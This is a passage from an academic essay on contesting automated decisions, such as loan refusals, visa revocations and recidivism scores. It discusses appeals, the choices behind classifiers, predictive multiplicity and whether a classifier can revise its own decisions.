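Checking takes time and money, and the bank may pass the expense on to other borrowers. Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to an explanation only if the cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a policy that imposed it. To keep the cost down, she would have decision-makers describe their rules in general terms instead of tailoring an explanation to each person. The free experts would lower the cost further because they see many cases and can spot patterns that no single applicant could. She would also ask for less explanation where the stakes are lower,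 or where many lenders use different models, so that one refusal matters less.

She cites existing laws as evidence that the cost is tolerable, including the American rule that lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. This supports her point about giving reasons, but reviewing objections is extra work. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health*, a study of South African court decisions, describes the trade-off for bodies that evaluate medical treatments. An accessible appeals process could relieve the courts, but it could also leave less money for involving the public in the original decision. Cost is therefore a good reason to keep the review of a small overdraft short, but a much weaker reason to have no review of a refused mortgage.

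### Objections that cannot change anything

Suppose the bank has an office that reads every objection and replies thoughtfully, but can't reopen a case or reach anyone who can. Applicants would soon stop sending evidence, and the staff would have little reason to check what they received. Vredenburgh notes that explanations and appeals depend on each other, since an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

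The premise that such a right holds nobody to account is the most disputable of the four, because a decider can face consequences without changing its decision. In Binns's version of the loan case, a bank that fails to justify a refusal might have to revise it, have a person reprocess it, or face a sanction. A large enough fine might well make the bank keep better records, but that mainly protects future applicants. The present applicant needs more because, as Vredenburgh argues, it is rational to make long-term plans only if you can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected. Someone who has arranged a house purchase around a loan needs the loan, so the bank shouldn't be able to pay a fine instead of correcting a decision when it still can.

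Institutions can consult people widely and still give them no way to reopen a decision. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a review of how hospitals and regional health bodies set priorities, found 12 papers that applied accountability for reasonableness, and the appeals condition was met in only one. In the Calgary health region in Canada, physicians and managers took part in consultations and votes on the budget but had few opportunities to revisit decisions afterwards. In Mbarali, a district in Tanzania, members of the public didn't know that they could appeal. *Improving district level health planning and priority setting in Tanzania* describes a project that had not yet set up a formal appeals mechanism, but members of the district's health management team reported that they could now appeal against decisions that the district medical officer had taken alone.

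But decisions have to become final at some point. A bank has to know how much money it has left to lend, and a surgeon can't take back a transplanted kidney because another patient has a better claim. Courts face this problem too. Babic and colleagues explain that American federal appeals courts typically accept the facts as the trial court found them and look only for legal errors, which stops the appeal from becoming a second trial.

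Finality of this kind limits when and on what grounds someone can reopen a decision, but it still allows revision on good grounds. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* advises the bodies that assess medical treatments to state who may appeal, on what grounds, to whom and by when, and to give a reasoned response to each appeal. An expert panel in *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness* also recommended defining in advance what counts as new evidence. A bank could follow this advice by allowing one review within, say, sixty days. But it couldn't reasonably refuse to look at new facts, as the courts do, because the parties to a trial have already had the chance to present evidence and dispute the other side's, whereas the loan applicant has only filled in a form. Her first review has to be open to new facts, and any later one could be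 narrower.

### Good grounds and pressure

A decision is revisable if the decider would change it when a challenge gives good grounds, but not merely because someone applies pressure. A bank that gave a loan to anyone who complained three times would reverse many refusals regardless of whether they were right. It would also favour people with the time and confidence to complain.

The relevance condition in Daniels and Sabin's framework helps identify good grounds for revising a decision. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes the "fair-minded" people in that condition as those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Proof that a debt no longer exists meets the condition, because even a rival applicant would have to admit that it bears on the decision, but a customer's threat to move his company's accounts elsewhere fails it. The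 bank can test itself by imagining the same objection from someone with no influence. If it would have given that person a different answer, it was responding to pressure.

In practice, pressure and evidence can be hard to separate. Suppose forty rejected loan applicants complain to the bank in the same week. Their number puts pressure on the bank, which shouldn't approve the loans just to stop the complaints. But if all forty had recently paid off instalment plans, their number would also be strong evidence that the bank's records were out of date. American discrimination law similarly relies on patterns because unfairness is hard to detect in a single case. Vredenburgh cites a rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure becomes suspect if it selects members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. Employers then have to justify the procedure. The bank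 should likewise find out what the forty complaints have in common. Pressure can be a reason to review a case, as when a newspaper takes up one that the bank has ignored, but the bank should decide the case on the evidence.

### Revising one decision, the rule or the use of the system

In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for designated terrorist groups. Pamuk reports that the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half and didn't show the students its evidence. A student might object to the decision in her own case because she had quoted a slogan in order to criticise it. She might also object to the rule, for example if the tool treated an ordinary political phrase as support for terrorism. Or she might think that the government should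 not use software to search students' posts for their opinions at all. An official who could only reinstate her visa could not address the last two objections.

*Improving district level health planning* notes that the appeals condition covers both particular decisions and policies. Pamuk goes further, arguing that the public should be able to contest the whole system. In her view, people who are offered only recourse have to accept the system's terms and adapt to them. She thinks governments should justify the whole system in language the public understands, by standards the public has set through politics.

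Even changing a single decision can affect other people. Suppose the loan officer reads our applicant's job contract, agrees that it makes her a safer borrower, and gets the refusal reversed. Another applicant with the same score and an equally good contract never objected, and the bank doesn't know about his contract. It would be unfair to keep her waiting until the bank had found everyone like him. But now that the bank accepts such contracts as grounds for reversing a refusal, it should tell the other people it recently turned down, so that they can object too.

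A change to the rule affects many people who took no part in the dispute. If the applicant persuaded the bank to change its cost ratio to four to one, everybody with an estimate between 0.80 and 0.83 would qualify. The bank estimates that 17 to 20 in every hundred of them would fail to repay, and other customers might bear some of the loss through higher interest rates. The bank should therefore consider all these people's interests before it changes the threshold, even if the applicant's case is sympathetic. It shouldn't wait for her to complain if it already has evidence that the ratio is wrong. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* criticises accountability for reasonableness because it combines appeals and revision in a single condition, which suggests that somebody has to appeal first. By contrast, the court in the South African *Mazibuko* case treated the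 need to revise policy as part of the government's constitutional obligation.

The hardest cases concern whether to use a system at all. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, one of Pamuk's examples, analyses large data sets to estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home. Suppose such a tool identified some endangered children whom caseworkers would have missed, but parents had no effective way to question its scores. If the authority stopped using it, some of those children might be hurt, but continuing to use it might break up families on grounds they couldn't challenge. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm, if people have no opportunity to understand how to comply with the rules. She is more willing to allow them when an institution is giving out benefits. On that view, the authority shouldn't remove a child because of a score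 that nobody can explain to the parents, but it might still use the score to decide which families to offer help.

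## The choices behind a classifier's output

The bank refused the loan applicant because her score of 0.80 fell below its threshold of 0.83. If she asks what choices led to those two numbers, a full answer has to cover the target, the training data, the features, the measure of error, the threshold, and technical settings such as the random seed. Different people made these choices, sometimes without a reason, and she can't work any of them out from her score.

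In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of work on such systems in government, and add to this list decisions about which people to include, how to fill in missing values and how often to retrain. They argue that a system's goal is a political decision for stakeholders, not technicians, to make. The technicians' job is to set out the options and the consequences of each.

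### The target

The target has to be something that past records contain, so developers often use a proxy for what the deployer wants to know. In a well-known American case, health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm they used predicted each patient's future health costs. This looked reasonable because sick people tend to have higher costs and insurers already record them.

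Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that the algorithm predicted costs well, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who saw only the score could not have known that it forecast spending.

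Predictions of reoffending raise a similar problem. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi's target is whether someone reoffends and returns to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Working this out from the records is slow, because people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. The American tool COMPAS avoids that work by using re-arrest as its target. But an arrest isn't a conviction, and police arrest some groups more often than others, so people could get a high score partly because of how the police treat their group.

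For some decisions, there is no fact to predict. Hüllermeier (2021) points out in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* that tomorrow's weather will be a fact whatever the forecast, but that there is no such fact about which therapy a patient should have. In such cases, developers may train a model on past decisions by doctors or recruiters, which treats those decisions as correct even though they may have been poor or biased.

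### Training data and features

The German loan data left out everyone the bank had refused. Hüllermeier describes this as a general difficulty with learning from past decisions, because the records don't show what would have happened if the decision had been different.

Even careful developers have to make choices about data that affect everyone's scores. Singh and Castillo trained new models on Catalan prison records and tested them on people released in 2019. For people released between 2015 and 2018, five years had not yet passed since their release, so the records could show who had already reoffended but not who would stay out of prison for the full five years. Singh and Castillo included the 1,958 who had reoffended and left out the rest, because the other arrangements they tried gave less accurate models. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared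 with 29% of those released in 2019. A prisoner could not discover this choice from a risk score.

In 2009, RisCanvi's developers chose its 43 features from more than 100 candidates, using statistical tests and expert advice. Twenty describe things that can't change, such as a person's age at their first crime, and 23 describe things that can, such as education. Singh and Castillo added a rule that progress on the changeable features could never raise a prisoner's score. Without such a rule, a model may penalise progress if it happens to correlate with worse outcomes in the data. The loan applicant could reasonably ask whether her bank's model has a similar safeguard, and which facts about her it has no feature for.

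### The measure of error

Training searches for the formula with the least error on past cases, so someone has to decide what counts as error. Singh and Castillo's results show why this choice matters. The existing RisCanvi model correctly classified 71.5% of the people released in 2019, while a simple scoring model they trained correctly classified only 64.6%. Judged by accuracy alone, the prisons should keep RisCanvi, even though a model that rated everyone safe would have done about as well, since 71% of these people did not reoffend.

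The two models made very different mistakes. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5.2% of those who didn't. The new model missed 17.0% and wrongly flagged 43.0%. Singh and Castillo preferred a measure that gives equal weight to reoffenders and non-reoffenders, on which the new model scored 70.0% and RisCanvi 55.3%. Someone worried about public safety might agree with them, but a prisoner who would not reoffend would be much better off with RisCanvi.

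Sometimes nobody consciously makes this choice. The analyst in the delivery example minimised distance because that was the standard approach. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that people with a familiar tool tend to see every problem as suited to it. Hüllermeier adds that the usual practice of optimising average performance may sacrifice a minority to benefit a larger group.

### The threshold

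Once the bank has stated its costs, the threshold is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that it loses 5,000 euros when a borrower defaults and earns 1,000 when a borrower repays. If it lent to 100 people with the applicant's estimate, about 80 would repay, earning it 80,000 euros, and about 20 would default, costing it 100,000. It would lose 200 euros per loan on average, so it refuses her. In general, if $p$ is the probability of repayment, $G$ the gain from a repaid loan and $L$ the loss from a default, lending pays when

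$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

With these figures, the threshold is 5,000/6,000, or about 0.83. Suppose instead that a default costs the bank only 3,000 euros, perhaps because it recovers more of its money. The threshold falls to 3,000/4,000, or 0.75, and lending to her earns 200 euros on average instead of losing 200, so the bank approves her even though its prediction has not changed.

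In philosophy of science, "inductive risk" is the risk of error when people accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, hold that deciding how much of this risk to take is an ethical choice. A bank that lends only when the predicted probability of repayment is at least 5/6 will turn away up to five people who would repay in order to avoid one who wouldn't. With a threshold of 3/4, it would turn away at most three.

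The bank's calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, observe that many systems treat a decision as if it had only one objective. They propose rating every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder, then using the predicted probabilities to calculate each action's expected rating for each stakeholder. For the bank, a default would rate 0 and a repaid loan 1. A refusal would rate 5/6, because earning nothing is five-sixths of the way from losing 5,000 euros to gaining 1,000. Approving the applicant would have an expected rating of 0.80 for the bank, just below the 0.83 for refusing her.

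Suppose she also rates a repaid loan 1 and a default 0, and rates a refusal 0.30. Her expected rating for approval is then 0.80. A rule that averaged the two parties' ratings would approve the loan, because approval would average 0.80 and refusal 0.57.

Vineis and colleagues allow many other rules for combining ratings, so somebody still has to choose one. Using the same scale for both parties also equates the bank's worst outcome with the applicant's, though one may be far worse than the other. Vineis and colleagues assume that people report their preferences honestly, but an applicant who understood the system would have a motive to exaggerate how bad a refusal would be. Even so, writing down the ratings would make it obvious that the threshold of 0.83 is based only on the bank's money.

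### Settings and the random seed

Training also depends on settings that have little to do with lending. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish intentional choices, which reflect what the developers know about the problem, from conventional and arbitrary ones. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step of training, is often set by convention. The random seed is an arbitrary number that starts the computer's random number generator, which may then determine the model's initial weights or which past loans each decision tree learns from.

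If an applicant asked why the random seed was 42 and not 43, there would be no reason to give. This matters when the seed affects someone's result, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on the seed.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses Black and colleagues' phrase "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would have approved, the applicant may have grounds to question whether the refusal was fair or objective.

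### Correct decisions and equally good models

How much this disagreement proves depends on what counts as a correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues define two standards, both of which take the bank's own aims as given. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which means approving people who will repay and refusing people who won't. Nobody can check this on the day of the decision.

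A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability that people with the applicant's features repay. If $p(x)$ is that probability, $\tau$ the threshold, and 1 and 0 stand for approval and refusal, the epistemically correct decision is

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bank's actual decision, $\hat{d}(x)$, uses the model's estimate $\hat{p}(x)$ instead. Suppose the true probability for people like the applicant is 0.86. Refusing her is epistemically incorrect, whether or not she would have repaid. If the true probability is 0.78, refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. A complaint that the 0.83 threshold is too strict falls outside both definitions, because Freiesleben and colleagues chose to examine the bank's beliefs and not its norms.

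Since nobody knows the true probability, the bank relies on one of the many models it could have had. Researchers call a set of equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Most definitions admit any model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Freiesleben and colleagues instead admit models from the same selection procedure, with the same data and minimum performance but different choices along the way. They argue that such models also fit what the developers know about the problem, which similar accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

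### What a split among the models proves

Suppose the bank repeats its procedure and obtains 100 such models, of which 62 refuse the applicant and 38 approve her. Theorem 4 in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper gives a lower bound on the probability that the procedure gets her case wrong:

$$P\big(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\big) \;\geq\; \min\big\{P(\hat{d}(x)=1),\; P(\hat{d}(x)=0)\big\}$$

The probabilities here are taken over the models that the procedure might produce. The proof considers two cases. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, the 62 models that refuse her are wrong. If refusal is correct, the 38 models that approve her are wrong. Nobody knows which case applies, but at least 38 of the 100 models are wrong about her either way, so the bound is 0.38.

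The bank can train only a limited number of models, so it has to estimate the bound from a sample, and the estimate is too low on average. Suppose the models the procedure can produce are evenly split on someone, and the bank trains just two. Half the time the two will agree, giving an estimate of 0, and half the time they will disagree, giving 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, but the true figure is 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the bank has recorded the features correctly. All 100 models would use the applicant's out-of-date instalment plan, and the bound would not reflect that error.

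The bound of 0.38 measures how unreliable the bank's procedure is for someone with her features, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. Her refusal came from one of the 62 models that refuse her. All 62 are wrong if approval is correct, and none is wrong if refusal is correct, so the probability that her refusal is wrong is the probability that approval is correct. The bank can't get that probability by counting the models. It would need to know how often a split of 62 to 38 occurs among people who should be approved and among people who should be refused.

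The smaller of two shares can't be more than half, so the bound can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. The bound can also be 0 when every model is wrong, for instance because they all learned from the same unrepresentative loans. Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision, but the theorem seems to support a weaker conclusion. A split of 62 to 38 is a good reason to review the refusal, which is what Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires, but it doesn't show that approving her would be better.

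Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to tell people about such splits. They add that the bank should draw the models at random, without regard to the person's features. Otherwise, an applicant close to the threshold could probably find an accurate model that approves her, and a bank that wanted to defend a refusal could probably find one that rejects her.

The same split can also arise in different ways. The 100 estimates might all lie between 0.80 and 0.86, which would mean the models largely agree about the applicant and the threshold happens to fall in the middle. Or they might run from 0.40 to 0.95, which would mean the data hardly settle how risky she is. One of the measures in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) is the range of probabilities the models predict for a person. If the bank reported this range along with the split,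 the applicant would know whether to argue about the threshold or offer more information about herself.

### How many people get conflicting predictions

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same minority share, which they call the conflict ratio. In one experiment, they used data on American defendants from research on COMPAS to examine a complete set of more than 2 million small decision trees with comparable performance. The trees gave conflicting predictions in about 52% of cases. When the researchers trained just 500 trees in a more ordinary way, by varying the data and settings, they found conflicts in 48% of cases.

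These figures include everyone on whom even one model disagrees with the rest. With 2 million models, that condition is very easy to meet, so the result doesn't mean that half the defendants faced something like a coin toss.

The amount of disagreement between models also depends on what the researchers vary. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. They trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, changing only the settings, and the models mostly agreed even on the unpredictable cases. The disagreement among just 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, reflected the true uncertainty much more closely. A bank that tried only different seeds might therefore assure an applicant that her result was stable when a slightly different set of past loans would have changed it.

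Researchers must also decide how much less accurate than the best model another model can be and still count as equally good. In an experiment on predicting employment from American survey data, Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a gap of 10 percentage points. The best model was right 77.6% of the time, so a model with 68% accuracy qualified. A bank could fairly object that it would never have used a model that much less accurate.

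Singh and Castillo allowed a gap of only one percentage point and found less disagreement. Their 78 models were unanimous about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the threshold. The models weighted the features quite differently, so they weren't copies of each other. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, on fairness between groups and rewarding progress, may have reduced the disagreement by ruling out other models.

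Agreement on this scale doesn't make the predictions accurate. Singh and Castillo prove a formula for the least agreement possible among a set of models with a given error rate. Their simple scoring model got roughly 35% of cases wrong. If 78 models each had that error rate and spread their errors as evenly as possible, pairs of them would agree only about 54% of the time. The actual models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

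When a professional makes the final decision, conflicting scores matter only if they change what the professional does. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that research on multiplicity generally hasn't tested whether they do.

### Averaging, abstaining and giving the benefit of the doubt

A bank might reply that it can remove the problem by taking a majority vote of many models or averaging their estimates. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) favours combining models when no single interpretation of the data is best. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that much of the literature emphasises this solution.

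Taking a majority vote among models greatly reduces the effect of the random seed, provided there are enough models. Suppose that 38% of the models the bank's procedure can produce would approve the applicant. A vote of five random models would approve her about 28% of the time, so her result would still depend heavily on luck. A vote of 101 would approve her less than 1% of the time.

The larger committee would consistently refuse the loan applicant, but its decision could still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* stresses that multiplicity concerns whether predictions agree, not whether they are correct. All 101 models would use the same target, features and threshold, so voting would not change those choices. If the health system had spent too little on a sick patient, she would gain nothing from 101 models agreeing about her future costs. And if the bank disclosed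 only the committee's decision, the loan applicant would never learn that 38% of its models predicted in her favour. Singh and Castillo also object that combining models makes the result harder to interpret.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes another approach, which finds groups of people about whom two models strongly disagree and adjusts the models' predictions to reduce the disagreement. If the bank knows how many people in such a group repaid, it can correct whichever model was less accurate for that group. This is better than averaging the two predictions, but the bank can't do it for kinds of applicants it has always refused.

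The bank could also abstain from an automated decision when its models disagree too much. Hüllermeier thinks a responsible system should be able to do this, and Frohnapfel and colleagues advise deployers to involve a person in cases with a high conflict ratio. The applicant would then have a chance to be heard, which a vote doesn't give her. But the bank would need another threshold to decide whether a minority share of 0.38, or of 0.10, was enough to abstain. If it sent every disagreement to a person, and its models disagreed as often as Singh and Castillo's did, staff would decide roughly three in ten cases. They would still never see the cases in which all the models made the same mistake.

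Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, in keeping with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They compare this policy to a built-in appeal, since prisoners rarely have the information to argue that another valid model would have given them a lower score. In their test, the policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the single scoring model, but it missed 31.1% of those who did, compared with 17.0%. When they weighted the two groups equally, the policy did better than voting or picking a model at random. This is probably partly because the training data contained too many people who reoffended, which made the models too quick to predict reoffending.

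They recommend the policy for punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the person judged. A bank that adopted it would lend to our applicant, because 38 of its 100 models approve her. It would also have to lend to people whom 99 of the models reject. Each default costs 5,000 euros, so the bank would probably want more than one model to approve an applicant before it lent to them.

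## Why a classifier cannot revise its own decision

A bank can average its models, send close cases to staff or give applicants the benefit of the doubt, but it chooses among these policies before anybody objects. After the refusal, the loan applicant may have something to tell the bank that it didn't know or hadn't considered. The argument that a classifier can't respond to her by itself has four steps:

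1. A trained classifier is a fixed function of its features, so the same features always give the same output.
2. An objection can therefore change the output only by changing a feature.
3. Most objections don't show that a feature is wrong. They bring up a fact that no feature records, or they attack the rule.
4. So the classifier alone can't respond to most objections.

The first step describes ordinary practice in lending. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), a report on building a credit model, calls the finished model "static". A model that kept learning after deployment would change, but it would learn from new repayments and defaults, not from an applicant's letter. (Language models can read a letter, which makes them a different case.)

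The bank's estimate, $\hat{p}(x)$, depends only on the applicant's features $x$, and the formula has no input for what she writes in her letter. The bank could still approve her by lowering the threshold or replacing the model, but then people at the bank, not the classifier, would have responded to her.

The word "most" in the third step is a guess about what people complain about, and the argument holds without it. If even some good objections don't change the features, a bank that relies only on its classifier will turn away some people whose objections are right.

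*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts objections by whether they target the output, the reasoning that led to it or the model as a whole. It sets aside objections to the input as trivial because resolving them doesn't require changing the model. That makes sense for someone designing a system, but these objections matter to an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

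### Three objections to one refusal

Suppose the bank has switched to a model with three different features. It starts every applicant at 2.3, adds 0.4 for an income above 3,000 euros a month, subtracts 0.6 for arrears in the past two years, and subtracts 0.3 for a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. These weights are again invented. The applicant has arrears and lives in such a postcode, and the bank has recorded her income as 2,300 euros. Her total is again 1.4 and her estimate is again 0.80, but she needs a total of about 1.61 to reach the threshold of 5/6.

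She first objects that she earns 3,200 euros and that somebody at the bank swapped the digits. With the right income, her total is 1.8 and her estimate is 0.86, so the bank should approve the loan.

Theorem 5 in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper sets out why the bank should accept this result. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the features in the bank's file and $x$ her true features. As before, $\hat{d}$ is the bank's actual decision and $d$ the epistemically correct one. The theorem assumes that the model's decisions are epistemically correct when its inputs are. If she can prove her true features, and they change the decision, then

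$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq \hat{d}(x) = d(x),$$

so the original refusal was epistemically incorrect.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank can't dismiss an approval by saying that nobody knows whether its model is correct, because it relied on the same model to refuse the applicant. They would also give people "what-if" access, which lets them try a limited number of other inputs. The applicant could then enter an income of 3,200 and see whether it changes the decision before she collects her payslips.

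Even for this objection, the classifier performs only part of the revision. A person has to compare the payslip with the file, decide that the payslip is genuine and enter the new figure.

Her second objection is that she fell behind on her bills because she spent six weeks in hospital, and that she paid everything soon after she came home. The bank's record of the arrears is accurate, but the model has no feature for their cause. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. If $Y=1$ means that she repays and $\tau$ is the threshold, then $e$ is overruling evidence when exactly one of these two probabilities is above $\tau$:

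$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, E=e).$$

The refusal may be epistemically correct given the features alone, but not once the bank considers the hospital stay. Their own example is a student accused of cheating who presents early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. A professor can consider this material, but a system with a fixed set of features can't.

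A loan officer would have to decide how much the hospital stay matters. The deduction of 0.6 reflects how past borrowers with arrears behaved on average, whatever the cause. Without any deduction, the applicant's total would be 2.0 and her estimate 0.88. The officer might still want to deduct something, since an illness can return. But the bank should approve her if her arrears deserve a deduction of less than about 0.39, roughly two-thirds of the usual one.

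The officer probably has no data on borrowers who fell behind while in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers usually have no model for the new evidence people bring. The applicant must then explain why the evidence changes her chances of repaying, and the two sides often end up negotiating.

They nevertheless think that the bank should listen, because beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They claim in Theorem 6 that, with ideal models, deciding on more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a threshold of one half, but it can fail for a threshold like the bank's. Suppose the bank approves a group of applicants who each have a 0.84 probability of repaying, so 16% of its decisions turn out wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.86. The bank now refuses the applicants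 at 0.82, most of whom would have repaid, and 48% of its decisions about the whole group turn out wrong.

The bank, though, is better off financially. It loses 5,000 euros on a default and earns 1,000 on a repaid loan, so its average gain per applicant rises from 40 euros to 80. Extra evidence can't lower the bank's expected profit if it costs little to collect and the bank interprets it correctly. That gives the bank a reason to hear about the hospital stay, but it doesn't guarantee that the bank will refuse fewer good borrowers.

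Her third objection is that her postcode shouldn't count. She accepts that the bank has her address right, and even that people in her area default more often, but she thinks it unfair to judge her by her neighbours. Like a complaint about the threshold, this objection falls outside Freiesleben and colleagues' theory.

The quickest response would be to delete the deduction of 0.3. Her total would rise to 1.7 and her estimate to 0.85, and the bank would approve her. But the training algorithm fitted all the weights together, so without the deduction the model would overestimate how often borrowers repay. If a third of past borrowers lived in such postcodes, refitting the model without the deduction would lower everyone's starting value by about 0.1, to 2.2. Her total would then be 1.6 and her estimate 0.832, just under the threshold of 0.833, so the bank would still refuse her. An applicant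 from another postcode whose total had been 1.7 would also drop to 1.6, and the bank would now refuse him as a result of her challenge.

The new model might not remove the postcode's influence. Freiesleben and colleagues note that leaving out a feature is often not enough, because other features can act as proxies for it. If people in her area tend to earn less, the new model might put more weight on income.

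### Retraining in response to one challenge

To add her case to the training data and fit the model again, the bank would need to record whether she repaid. She has no such outcome, like everyone else the bank has refused, because she never received the loan. If the bank recorded her as someone who repaid, it would be assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether she would repay.

It would also make almost no difference. Suppose the model's estimate is simply the share of similar applicants who repaid, which was 1,600 out of 2,000, or 0.8000. Adding her as a success makes it 1,601 out of 2,001, or 0.8001. To find out how many such records the bank would need, let $k$ be the number of added successes:

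$$\frac{1600+k}{2000+k} > \frac{5}{6} \quad\text{when}\quad k > 400.$$

To get the model to approve one applicant through retraining, the bank would have to invent more than 400 repaid loans. A model that estimates general patterns should not change much because of a single case, so retraining is a poor way to respond to one person's challenge.

Some models are much more sensitive to a single added record. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that in models that use past cases when making a prediction, adding one record identical to a person's own can reverse the result. The reversal would depend on the outcome the bank entered in that record, so it would not be evidence that the applicant will repay.

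The bank could instead add a feature for the cause of arrears. Its old records don't contain the cause, so somebody would have to decide how to fill the gaps. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) studied how small differences in training data affect disagreement between equally good models. On data for predicting people's incomes, the choice of how to fill in missing values moved the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%. A feature added for one applicant could therefore make other people's results depend on how the gaps were filled. And the next applicant might have a reason the bank hadn't thought of, such as an employer who paid wages late.

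Researchers have several terms for how one person's record affects other people's results. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "cross-influence" for how much the prediction for one case changes when another case is included in the training data or left out. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) discusses Black and Fredrikson's related idea of "leave-one-out unfairness", which concerns how stable a model is when a single training case is added or removed. One record among 2,000 may have very little effect. But a bank that retrains its model will probably also add the loans that have ended since the last training, and then the changes can be large.

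Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured such changes by training each of several models 100 times on different samples of simulated patients. The table shows the width of the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | 500 training cases | 5,000 training cases |
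|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 8 points |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 49 points | 15 points |

The models were about equally accurate, at 73% to 74%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have noticed none of this. When Miller and Blume kept the 500 training cases the same and changed only the random seed, the network's estimates still varied by about 14 points. Logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum our bank uses, gave identical estimates when they fitted it with a method that involves no randomness. Decisions flipped mostly for people near the threshold, where the loan applicant is.

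Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found a similar pattern in nine chemistry datasets. Two models trained on different resamples of the same data differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they classified 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules differently. Averaging five models cut these disagreements by 40% to 54%. Each resample left out more than a third of the original records, so the figures indicate what a thorough update might do, not the effect of adding one applicant. If the bank updated its model this way on her behalf, some other applicants would gain or lose loans for reasons unrelated to her hospital stay.

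Lenders also retrain their models on their own schedule. According to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, one large bank updates its behavioural models every month, while another lender does so less regularly. Such updates keep a model in line with how borrowers behave now. An applicant who is about to lose a house can't wait for the next update, which might not help her anyway.

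Retraining is a sensible response to the postcode objection, because that objection is about the rule applied to every applicant. Retraining would also make sense if hundreds of applicants turned out to have arrears because of hospital stays and the bank knew which of them had later repaid.

### Editing the model

Perhaps the bank could change only the part of the model that is wrong. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes classifier editing as modifying specific things a trained model has learned while preserving the rest. It adds that this remains difficult because training makes models' behaviour rigid.

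Editing is easier when people can state the change as a rule. With *FROTE* (2022), a method for models that use tabular data, a user writes a rule and the method adds training data to make the model follow it. The organisation can keep the original data, the rule and the new data, so an auditor can later trace why the model changed. *Editable XAI* (2026) presents a system that lets users rewrite the rules of a decision tree, then trains a model to match. Users can lock a threshold they have edited, or have training penalise changes to rules they want left alone. These controls limit how much else changes, which addresses part of the problem with retraining.

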